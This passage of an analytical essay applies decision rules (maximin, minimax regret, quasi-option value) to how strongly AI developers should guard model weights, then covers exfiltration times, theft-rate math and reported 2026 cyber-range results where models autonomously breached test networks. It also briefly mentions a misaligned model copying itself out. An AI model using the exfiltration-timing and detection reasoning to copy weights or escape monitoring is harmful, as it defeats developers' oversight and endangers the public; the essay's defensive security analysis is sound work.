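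With the other figures unchanged, minimax regret favours the high level only up to a cost of about 27 units, while maximin favours it up to 52. Two people who call themselves cautious could therefore disagree about any programme that costs between 27 and 52 units. At a cost of 45, expected loss favours the high level only if the chance of danger is above 86 per cent.

Minimax regret may also depend on a hidden probability. If the developer could choose only between the middle and high levels, the rule would always lead to the same choice as assuming a 50 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. A developer that adopted the rule because it distrusted its own estimates would in effect be relying on that probability instead.

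Savage gave an example of how this can lead to a poor choice. Someone offers to bet you, at even odds, that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under Savage's rule, which allows random choices, you would flip a coin to decide whether to accept. Savage expected his readers to think that accepting, and so betting against obsolescence, was a sound investment.

He still thought the rule could be useful when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with what one might lose under the alternatives. Someone told that another option is better can then reply that they can accept the most they could lose by ignoring the tip. Both tables above meet this test. In the first, the high level's largest regret is less than a fifth of the middle level's, and in the second, the middle level's largest regret is about a sixth of the high level's.

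### When strong security may fail

The cost table uses averages, so the 20 units for a dangerous model under high security already include a 5 per cent chance of theft. The worst outcome under high security is that the weights are stolen anyway. Even RAND's SL5 would plausibly, but not certainly, stop the most capable states. The next table lists the outcomes with and without theft separately for a dangerous model, with high security back at its original cost of 10.

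| Security level | No thief gets through | A thief can defeat only low security | A thief can defeat low and middle security | A thief can defeat every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 202 | 202 |
| High | 10 | 10 | 10 | 210 |

The worst outcomes are now 200, 202 and 210, so maximin picks low security. If theft is possible at every level, the worst case is a theft after paying for strong security. Minimax regret still picks high security, because the largest regrets are 198, 192 and 10.

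The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar problem that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson posed in 1997. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it. The lake might also recover without treatment or die despite it. The lake's death counts as 12 units of harm, and the chemical adds 5 by harming animals that drink the water. Under maximin, the lake should be left untreated, since the worst case is 17 units of harm with treatment and 12 without. Under minimax regret, it should be treated, since the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without.

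Hansson defended maximin's answer because he thought precaution meant avoiding the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke had argued in 1993 that minimax regret was the better precautionary rule, partly because it can recommend protection that may not work. On this point their rule suits weight security much better, since no developer can promise that its defences will hold.

The choice under minimax regret can still depend on how the developer describes the outcomes. If high security costs 45, the rule picks the middle level when the developer uses averages. When the developer separates the outcomes as above, the largest regrets become 198, 157 and 45, and the rule picks the high level.

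### How an unused option changes the choice

A developer could also choose not to train the model. Suppose this costs 100 units if the model would have been ordinary, because the company gives up a useful product, but only 10 if it would have been dangerous, because the company might have had to withhold it anyway. High security again costs 45, and the totals are averages as before.

| Option | Cost if ordinary | Cost if dangerous | Largest regret before adding "do not train" | Largest regret after adding it |
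|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5 | 100 | 45 | 90 |
| Middle | 3.5 | 62 | 7 | 52 |
| High | 45.25 | 55 | 42.75 | 45 |
| Do not train | 100 | 10 | – | 97.5 |

Not training has the largest regret of any option, so the developer rejects it. But including it as an option moves the choice from middle to high security. It changes the best possible result for a dangerous model from 55 to 10, which adds 45 units to every security level's regret in that column. The middle level's largest regret was already in that column, so it rises by the full 45 units. The high level's largest regret rises by less because it previously had no regret there.

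Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and compares the reversal to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and so switches from chicken to duck. Maximin and expected loss don't have this problem, because adding an option can change the choice only if the new option is the best.

Savage conceded that minimax regret therefore can't identify the best option, but said nobody he knew of claimed it could. He considered it a rule of thumb for cases where judgements of probability are too vague. His test for when to trust the rule helps here. Before the developer adds the new option, the middle level's largest regret is 7, far below the others. Afterwards the high level has the lowest largest regret, but only by 45 to 52, which is a weak reason to spend 45 units on security.

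Savage also thought the reversal looked less strange when a group was making the choice. A banquet committee about to order chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. Similarly, some of a company's leaders may expect an ordinary model while others fear a dangerous one. If the worried leaders learn that they could push for not training the model at all, the others may well offer stronger security as a compromise.

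A developer minimising regret still has to decide which options to count when calculating it. Halpern and Leung (2016) point out in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* that it is unclear whether to include opportunities already given up. Once training has begun, for instance, the developer can no longer choose not to start. With the same model and the same thieves, the developer in the example picks high security if it still counts that option and the middle level if it doesn't.

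### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

The best-known attack on maximin is a reply to the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would use maximin to choose its basic institutions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) describes a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires the New Yorker to take the dull job, however safe the flight and however much better the Chicago job.

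Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a very unlikely disaster decide everything. In the original worked example, a developer using maximin would choose high security even if the chance of danger were one in a million. It would accept a loss of about 10 units, when the average loss under low security would be about 2.5.

A common form of this objection is that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein thinks this fails because it assumes that people know the probabilities, while defenders of maximin recommend the rule for cases where nobody does. A developer has no statistics on how often new models turn out to be dangerous, unlike Harsanyi's traveller, who can look up how often planes crash.

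The objection is strong again under bounded uncertainty, as Sunstein accepts. If a developer is confident that the chance of danger is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, low security is best throughout that range, but maximin still selects the high level. A more reasonable version of the rule would keep some of maximin's caution but use what the developer knows, by calculating expected costs with the most pessimistic probability in the range. For a range of 2 to 20 per cent, the developer would then choose the high level, which costs 12.2 on average at 20 per cent, against 15.2 for the middle level. For a range of 2 to 10 per cent, it would choose the middle level. If high security cost 45, the developer would choose the middle level in both cases.

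Harsanyi also argued that maximin is sensible only when its results are about as good as those of maximising expected utility. Sunstein partly agrees in his earlier paper *Maximin* (2020), which calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but lists four conditions under which it may be attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or bad enough to outweigh its low probability, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may justify eliminating it anyway. The other two are fat tails, where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and Knightian uncertainty.

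### Conditions for a precautionary principle

Precautionary principles call for guarding against serious harm before there is proof that it will happen. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make one precise by limiting maximin to the cases where Rawls had thought it reasonable. The decision makers must have no reliable probabilities and must care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and the threats must be realistic.

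Sunstein quotes one of Gardiner's examples. With option A you either get $100 or get shot, and with option B you either get $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the odds are unknown, most people would choose B, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

A developer's probability estimates are least reliable at the start of training, when it has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do. Later tests narrow the range of possible abilities, which weakens the case for using maximin. But the developer learns little from these tests about the chance of theft, because that also depends on attackers whose plans it can't observe.

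Whether a theft would be unacceptable depends on the model. By mid-2026, criminals could get Claude Opus 4.5's hacking ability from a free model, while someone who stole Mythos Preview that April could have done lasting damage. A developer that doesn't yet know which kind of model it has can reasonably assume that a theft might be unacceptable. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing by the worst case also requires that the cautious option guarantee an acceptable minimum. Strong security doesn't guarantee one, because a thief may still succeed.

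The hardest condition to meet is that the developer must have little to gain from weaker security. Sunstein says that a rule limited to such cases risks being trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. In real disputes about regulation, precautions usually cost a great deal. Weight security falls between these extremes. A company gives up little if it keeps its weights in a guarded data centre and otherwise works much as before, but it gives up a lot if it can't sell its newest model or train across several sites.

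One reply is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can compensate for them, which is how Jonathan Aldred interpreted the condition in 2013. This would justify very expensive security against a theft that might kill millions, but hardly against one that erases a company's lead. Another reply is to choose precautions that have other benefits, like the "dual purpose" measures Chisholm and Clarke recommended for climate policy. Controls that also stop a misaligned model from copying itself out are a good example, because they may be worth having even if no one tries to steal the weights.

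The threat must also be realistic, and according to Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree on this requirement. Theft by a state easily meets it, and so does the use of a stolen model for hacking, since freely available models can already build working attacks. It is less clear how much a stolen model would help someone cause a pandemic. Sunstein notes that people need at least a rough idea of a threat's probability to dismiss it as unrealistic, but Gardiner's principle is for cases where they have no reliable estimate of that probability.

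Gardiner's principle thus fits weight theft well only when the model's abilities are very uncertain and the controls are cheap. Other critics doubt that any single principle captures what precaution means. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several navigation practices match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

### A catastrophe on both sides

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) recommends special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. In the 2024 article, he writes that strong measures help people sleep better, and that if they turn out to be excessive, "well, so be it". A developer can be this relaxed about excessive security only if it can't itself lead to a catastrophe.

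High security might itself lead to serious harm if the controls slowed a careful developer enough for a reckless rival to build a dangerous model first. In the original example, where high security costs 10, suppose that only the high level could cause such a delay, and let H be the total cost if the rival does build first. Under maximin, the high level is still the choice if H is below 62, the worst cost at the middle level, and the middle level is the choice above that. Under minimax regret, the switch comes at a lower H, 44.5, if the developer's own model would have been ordinary. Nobody can estimate the harm from a rival's future model closely enough to tell whether H is above or below either figure.

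If the worst result of both theft and delay is human extinction, maximin gives no reason to guard against one rather than the other. Sunstein made a broader version of this point in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He called the strongest forms of the principle "literally paralyzing" because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A developer also can't solve the problem by guarding against every catastrophe at once, because engineers working to prevent theft aren't available to help keep a model from misbehaving.

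Part of the problem disappears if only realistic threats count, as Gardiner requires. Controls that slow a developer by 10 per cent are unlikely on their own to erase a three-month lead, but controls that halve its pace could do so within months. A precautionary test can therefore allow modest controls while ruling out very disruptive ones.

Even for the disruptive controls, the fear of a reckless rival isn't a clear reason to choose weaker security, because the rival might instead steal the developer's poorly guarded weights. The same disaster is then possible with either low or high security. To choose between them, the developer has to judge which route to disaster is more likely, but maximin doesn't use probabilities.

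## The value of keeping weights secure until more is known

Maximin, minimax regret and the expected-loss rule all assume that a developer chooses the security level once, but a developer can choose again after learning more about the model from tests. If the weights have been kept secure, the developer can then keep or relax the controls, whereas if they have been exposed, a thief may already have a copy and the test results may come too late to help. Securing the weights first therefore has an extra advantage, which economists call quasi-option value. It can be calculated from expected losses alone, so it matters even to a risk-neutral developer.

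### Forests, a ring road and a wild grass

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the concept in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered land that someone could develop but never restore, where better information about the consequences would arrive later. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. It showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, because the average leaves out the planner's ability to adapt later decisions to new information.

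Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, used a partly hypothetical case to estimate the value of keeping land undeveloped until more is known about what it might yield. Searchers had found a perennial wild relative of maize in a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to produce a maize that regrows each year. On the paper's assumptions, the expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing such land and only $0.76 billion from preserving it, but the option value of waiting to learn more was still about $0.33 billion. A planner should therefore develop the land at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance of learning more would develop it for any immediate gain.

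### A two-period example

Suppose a developer has to guard a model's weights for two periods of a few months each, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Stealing a dangerous model does 200 units of harm, and stealing an ordinary one does none. Without strong security, thieves have a 60 per cent chance of stealing the weights in each period. Strong security always stops them and costs 10 units per period.

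If no test results are coming, the developer should leave the weights exposed throughout, because that has the lowest expected cost. Thieves would have an 84 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.84 × 200, or 16.8. Securing the weights throughout costs 20, and switching halfway in either direction has an expected cost of 22.

Suppose that tests reveal at the end of the first period whether the model is dangerous. A developer that secures the weights from the start pays 10 for the first period and another 10 only if the model is dangerous, for an expected total of 11. A developer that leaves them exposed has an expected loss of 12 in the first period. If the model proves dangerous, this developer then secures the weights even though they may already have been stolen, because there is a 40 per cent chance that they have not. This adds 1 on average, for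 an expected total of 13.

| First period | Total cost without test results | Total cost with test results | Saving from the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Leave them exposed | 16.8 | 13 | 3.8 |

The prospect of test results reverses the choice, even though the model, the thieves and the cost of security haven't changed. The quasi-option value of securing the weights is how much more the developer saves from learning if it secures them first than if it doesn't. Here it is 9 − 3.8, or 5.2 units. This exceeds the 3.2 units that leaving the weights exposed would save without test results, so the developer should secure them first.

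With results on the way, the developer only has to compare the cost of security during the wait (10) with the expected loss during the wait (12), because it will secure a dangerous model in the second period whatever it did in the first.

Quasi-option value changes the developer's first-period decision only within a fairly narrow range, when the estimated chance of danger is between 8.3 and 11.9 per cent. If no test results are coming, the developer should secure the weights when the chance is above 11.9 per cent. If results are coming, the threshold falls to 8.3 per cent.

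There is little evidence about how large quasi-option value is in real decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 per cent of what people would pay for the improvement. The invented example is closer to the Costa Rican case, because raising the chance of danger from 10 to 20 per cent increases the expected loss from leaving the weights exposed throughout by 16.8, more than three times the quasi-option value.

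### What the number includes

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calculates the net advantage of preserving land when information is coming and subtracts the net advantage when it isn't. In its model, developed land is certainly lost, so later information is useless. Exposed weights may not be stolen in the first period, so the test results keep some of their value. An AI developer that applied the land model unchanged would count all 9 units and overstate the case for security.

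In the same paper, Fisher and Hanemann correct another economist, Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the total advantage of preservation. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the total advantage can be negative even though quasi-option value cannot. For example, if the chance of danger is only 5 per cent, securing the weights first costs 10.5 and leaving them exposed costs 6.5, so securing them is the worse choice even though the quasi-option value is still positive, at 3.6. Fisher and Hanemann do agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a proper decision analysis, not a separate benefit to include in it. A developer that has compared 11 with 13 has already counted it, and adding another 5.2 units to the case for security would count it twice.

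The tests themselves are worth 5.8 units to the developer, because they reduce the cost of its cheapest plan from 16.8 to 11.

Finance has a related concept, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows how the two concepts differ. In one of its examples, a project costs 1 unit and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Starting now brings an expected profit of 1. An investor who waits one period will learn the outcome first and can invest only if the project will succeed, for an expected profit of 1.5. But that profit comes a period later. If the investor values a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit today, waiting is worth 1.35 and is the better choice. At 0.6, waiting is worth only 0.9, so starting now is better.

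The quasi-option value in this example is 0.45 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, because learning has some value to anyone who waits. Dixit and Pindyck's measure, which also accounts for the profit the investor could have made by starting at once, is 0.35 in the first case and zero in the second. It is therefore a more direct test of whether waiting is worthwhile, while quasi-option value measures how much of the benefit comes from learning. A developer in a close race resembles the impatient investor. It may learn a great deal by holding back and still lose more from the delay than it gains from the information.

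*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to the timing of AI companies' releases, not to the protection of weights. In its model, a company chooses between cheap updates that it can easily reverse and expensive changes of direction that it can't.

### Money sunk in precaution

The two-period example assumes the developer can drop its controls as soon as the tests show the model is ordinary. If it can't, securing the weights first costs 20 whatever the tests show, while leaving them exposed still costs 13. The prospect of learning more then favours leaving them exposed, and the quasi-option value of securing them is −3.8. Evidence on whether security costs end in practice is mixed, so the intermediate cases matter. With these figures, the developer should secure the weights first only if it has at least a 78 per cent chance of being able to lift the controls promptly if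 the model is ordinary.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility in pollution policy. If a pollutant stays in the air for decades, a government can relax its limits after good news but can do little after bad news, so the possibility of bad news justifies stricter limits now. If the pollutant disappears quickly but companies have to buy long-lived equipment to control it, bad news is manageable, but good news leaves the companies with equipment they didn't need. That possibility justifies looser limits. Both arguments depend on uncertainty, because someone who knew the future exactly would not regret even a permanent decision.

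Weight security involves both kinds of irreversibility. A stolen file is like the lasting pollutant, and a shielded building is like the equipment. Suppose that part of the 20 units for two periods of security pays for a building, which the developer must buy when it first secures the weights and cannot resell. If the building costs more than 5 of the 20 units, the developer does better to leave the weights exposed until it has the test results. If later models can also use the building, only part of its price is sunk for this one. A developer can in principle impose an approval rule for three months and pay for only those three months. Quasi-option value is therefore a better argument for using such controls early than for building early.

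Economists have studied these opposing effects mainly for climate change. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) weighs the case for emitting less today, to avoid permanent environmental damage, against the case for investing less in pollution control that may turn out to be wasted. Pindyck reports that in Kolstad's two-period model the balance depends on how quickly greenhouse gases decay, how quickly the equipment wears out and how much good the controls are likely to do. In a second paper, covering twenty ten-year periods, Kolstad found that only the sunk investment mattered, which favoured less action in the near term.

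Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails both conditions economists had used to establish when the prospect of learning justifies more caution now. These conditions were sufficient but not necessary, so failing them left the question open. Ulph and Ulph derived another condition.

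Whether the choice is all-or-nothing also matters. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* notes that some of the original conclusions need modifying when land can be developed in part. Security, too, is a matter of degree. But Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the case for delaying an irreversible investment holds widely even when the investment can be partial.

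A developer could check the condition in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that information should be worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility. The original example meets this condition because the test results save 9 units if the weights are secure and 3.8 if they are exposed. If the developer can't relax the controls, the results save nothing when the weights are secure and still save 3.8 units when they are exposed, so the condition fails.

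The climate models that support waiting are a poor guide to weight theft. Kolstad's long-run result depends on warming being slow enough that governments can always make up for past emissions by emitting slightly less later. Waiting is better in Pindyck's own models because a policy incurs a large sunk cost at once, while a short delay adds only a short period's emissions. But a thief can take all of a model's weights during a short delay, and stronger security the following month would not undo the theft.

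Models of sudden catastrophe are a closer match for the leak of model weights. Pindyck describes a 1994 model by Clarke and Reed in which a disaster may permanently reduce welfare to zero. In that model, people should pollute less if pollution raises the probability of disaster steeply enough, but more if the probability doesn't depend on pollution, because restraint won't protect them. Similarly, the value of a developer's security depends on how much it affects the chance that a dangerous model gets out. If a rival's equally capable model is likely to leak anyway, strong security protects the public much less.

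In a study of a pollutant that accumulates, Saphores and Carr found that small uncertainty had no simple effect, because the two irreversibilities had opposing effects, but that emissions should fall immediately when uncertainty was large enough. A developer is most uncertain about a model while still training it, so this result gives some support to a high default level of security during that period. But Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, points out that political inflexibility can make a policy hard to reverse, just as sunk costs can. A security control is similarly hard to reverse if nobody at the company dares to remove it, even if it required no equipment.

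### Whether waiting brings an answer

The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. A developer therefore needs a reasonable expectation that tests will resolve it before the period ends. In the two-period example, suppose the results might not arrive in time, and the chance that they do is the same whether the weights are secure or exposed. The developer should secure the weights first only if that chance is above about 62 per cent. Otherwise it is too likely to have to pay for the second period as well.

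Some dangers are easier to test for than others. Once a model is finished, testers can give it real software flaws and see within days whether it produces working attacks. But they can't safely let someone try to cause a pandemic with the model's help, so they have to rely on partial substitutes, such as how well the model explains laboratory procedures, and experts may disagree about what the results mean.

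It is also easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it doesn't. One working attack proves that the ability exists, but a failed attempt may mean only that the testers gave poor instructions or stopped too early. This is a problem for the asymmetry claim, because a developer relaxes its controls based on the less reliable kind of result. The tests don't have to be perfect, though. If they clear every ordinary model, securing the weights first remains the cheaper plan in the example as long as they miss fewer than about 28 per cent of dangerous models.

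Strong security may slow the learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) distinguish information that arrives independently of development from information available only through development. Biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil there. The need to drill strengthens the case for at least some development.

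A developer can run most tests of a model's abilities on secure machines, but some discoveries depend on wider access. Thousands of outside users may find abilities that a small team of vetted testers missed, and a developer that keeps its model on an isolated network has no outside users. In the example, if a developer with exposed weights were certain to get an answer by the end of the first period, security would be worthwhile only if a developer with secure weights had at least a 78 per cent chance of getting one by then. Much of this problem disappears if the developer can let outsiders use the model without weakening the protection of its weights. Brundage's approach of guarding mainly the weights is meant to allow this.

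A developer can also learn from the security measures themselves. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* argues that even people who doubt that emissions cause warming have a reason to reduce them, because the reduction would help to show what does cause it. Raising emissions would also be informative, but it is a worse experiment because nobody can reverse it. A developer that tries strict controls for three months learns how much they slow its staff and can then drop them. Leaving the weights exposed to see whether anyone steals them is a much worse experiment, because the developer can't undo a theft and might not notice it.

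When a model's lead is short, test results can also come too late to be useful, even though the weights are still worth securing early on. Suppose free models will have caught up by the second period, so a theft then would do no further harm. With or without tests, securing the weights for the first period costs 10 and leaving them exposed costs 12. The developer should therefore secure the weights for the first period and then stop, whatever the tests find.

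### Buying the ability to secure later

A developer that finds strong security too expensive to use now can still prepare to adopt it quickly. Nevo recommends that the United States aim for this "optionality" by developing the tools for SL5 even if nobody deploys all of them immediately. The SL5 Task Force likewise aims to let American AI companies activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives the target as six months.

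Quasi-option value comes from securing the weights now, which keeps them from being stolen while the developer learns about the model. Optionality, which is easily confused with it, comes from preparing to secure the weights later, and it leaves the current model exposed in the meantime. If that model is stolen, the developer can still use its preparations to protect the next one, but not to recover the stolen one.

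The two-period example gives a rough idea of what such preparation is worth. Leaving the weights exposed at first costs 13 only because the developer can secure them as soon as the tests show danger. If the developer couldn't act on those results, the cost would be 16.8. So if strong security is not yet available in the first period, it is worth spending up to 3.8 units to have it ready for the second.

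Preparation can also be the best choice when strong security is available but expensive. If security costs 15 units per period instead of 10, securing the weights from the start costs 16.5 on average, and leaving them exposed throughout costs 16.8. Waiting for the tests and then securing only a dangerous model costs 13.5, and is still the cheapest option if preparation adds another 2 units. But at the original price of 10, securing the weights immediately costs 11, so preparation would be a poor substitute.

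These figures cover a single model, but a building or chip design can protect several. If each of a company's next five models independently has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will be. Preparation that looks too expensive for one model may therefore be worthwhile for the series. Pindyck's argument about unneeded equipment still applies, because the company cannot recover the money if none of the five models needs SL5.

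Nevo writes that optionality "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress". This is plausible for government-funded research or for features that chip makers add to their designs. It is less convincing for preparations inside an AI company, which take engineers away from other work. A company would also have to rehearse the stricter controls to know that they worked, and each rehearsal would interrupt research. These interruptions should still slow research far less than working under the controls permanently.

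Timing is a more serious difficulty. In 2025 Thiergart hoped to make SL5 available within three years, and the 2026 draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029. The draft also cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thought it likely that, without a change of course, AI would become capable of automated research before any company reached SL5. Companies may therefore develop the first models that warrant SL5 before they can keep the weights secure at that level.

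Until then, a developer can decide on each security measure separately. The developer should use a measure from the start of training if it is available, easy to lift and less of a burden than the risk it removes during testing. Measures that are too burdensome for a model of unknown ability, such as moving all work to an isolated network, are better prepared for later use. How well this preparation protects the model depends on how quickly the developer can put the measures into effect once a test shows they are needed.

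## Slow upgrades and fast theft after a jump in capability

A developer that waits for a test to show danger before strengthening security has to finish the upgrade before a thief copies the weights. Reaching a much higher security level takes months or years, while copying the weights can take hours. Until the developer finishes the upgrade, the model has less protection than it needs, and this period is its exposure window.

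### How long an upgrade takes

A developer can withdraw staff permissions, replace passwords or block a network connection within days. Vetting staff takes longer, and changes to buildings and chips take longest. The Task Force's target of activating SL5 within six months is realistic only for a company that has already made the slow preparations, which Thiergart and colleagues say "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

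The Task Force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. Even if the work stayed on schedule, a developer that found in December 2026 that its model was dangerous would wait one to three years for SL5. Nevo thinks the United States is years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states.

Smaller upgrades are slow too. Eight months after Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work, outside assessments reportedly still put the company at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputes the assessments. If they are roughly right, the effort had not brought it to SL4, though its controls may have improved a good deal.

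### How long a copy takes

The two-terabyte model from the earlier examples contains 16 trillion bits. The time a thief needs to send that much data out depends on the connection speed.

| Outbound speed | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 0.5 megabits per second | About a year |

Offices commonly have connections of a gigabit per second, and data centres have much faster ones. A developer that doesn't restrict outgoing traffic could have its weights stolen overnight.

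Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic with Claude Opus 4, before it knew whether that model required them. The limits, which the company called preliminary, were among more than 100 security controls. If a thief sends the model weights out quickly, security systems can block the unusual traffic, and sending them slowly means staying hidden for longer. Anthropic eventually wants limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to finish before being noticed.

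Suppose defenders have a 10 per cent chance each day of noticing a theft in progress. They would catch a thief who needs 18.5 days about 86 per cent of the time, but one who needs 4.4 hours only about 2 per cent of the time. Defenders may have less time than the table suggests. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut the time needed to transfer stolen weights from months to days. A developer should therefore set its limit well below the speed that seems safe for the full file.

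Traffic limits also don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. Anthropic's rule that two people must approve access to them is a better defence against that.

### The chance of theft during the wait

If thieves succeed at a steady average rate, λ, and the exposure window lasts for a time T, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − exp(−λT)

Here exp(−λT) is the chance that no theft happens. It shrinks by the same proportion every month. The table uses invented rates because nobody knows the real one.

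| Theft rate | One-month window | Six-month window | Two-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 1% | 6% | 21% |
| 5% a month | 5% | 26% | 70% |
| 20% a month | 18% | 70% | 99% |

If the theft rate is 5 per cent a month, a developer that needs six months to upgrade has a 26 per cent chance of losing the weights first. If it needs two years, the chance is 70 per cent. The chance depends only on the product of the theft rate λ and the upgrade time T, so halving either one reduces it by the same amount.

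The model is exposed from the moment it acquires the dangerous ability, which may be well before anyone decides to upgrade security. If testers take three months to find and confirm the ability and the upgrade takes another six, the model is exposed for nine months. At a theft rate of 5 per cent a month, the chance of theft over that period is 36 per cent.

A slow upgrade may also finish after the model has stopped being worth stealing. If the model's lead over free alternatives shrinks evenly over eight months, a thief who steals it after six months gains only a sixteenth as much as one who steals it on the first day. Unless a late theft could still cause lasting harm, a six-month upgrade does little to protect the model that prompted it, and a two-year upgrade protects only later models.

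The formula assumes that thieves start from outside and succeed at a constant rate, which is too optimistic if an intruder is already in the network. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft against operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, supported by access that a state has built up over decades. Such a group could enter a developer's network long before it held anything worth stealing, then wait. If the group could read internal messages, it might learn about a dangerous test result the same day the managers did.

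Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an intruder is already in a position to copy the weights as soon as they become valuable. If the risk of theft by everyone else is 5 per cent a month, this possibility raises the chance of theft during a six-month upgrade from 26 to 33 per cent. Even an upgrade that took only a day would leave a risk of about 10 per cent. The developer can reduce the risk from an existing intruder only by having good security before the jump.

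### From Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's tests in 2026 show how quickly a jump can happen. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model became the first to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

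AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer's network more closely than most test networks do. In earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left a way in for the model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the new range had stronger controls and no deliberate way in.

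| Model | Range | Successful attacks | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not reported (limit of 100 million tokens) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

OpenAI's models beat Zero Energy, a cyber test, the first time AISI used it. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the test and expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

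OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. In about four months, OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to succeeding every time. A company that began the Task Force's six-month activation when Sol came out would not have finished by the November tests. But Sol might have done better with more time or different instructions, so the real change may have been less abrupt.

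Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller but still large jump using different tests. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra real software and hardware to attack. The success rate rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, which is a reason not to treat Zero Energy as proof that the models can break into anything.

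AISI's range was easier to attack than a well-run company network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was monitoring the network and responding to attacks, so the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection. The range also had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker had already got inside. The test is therefore weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about what an intruder could do next. AISI regards the results as a minimum for what these models can do.

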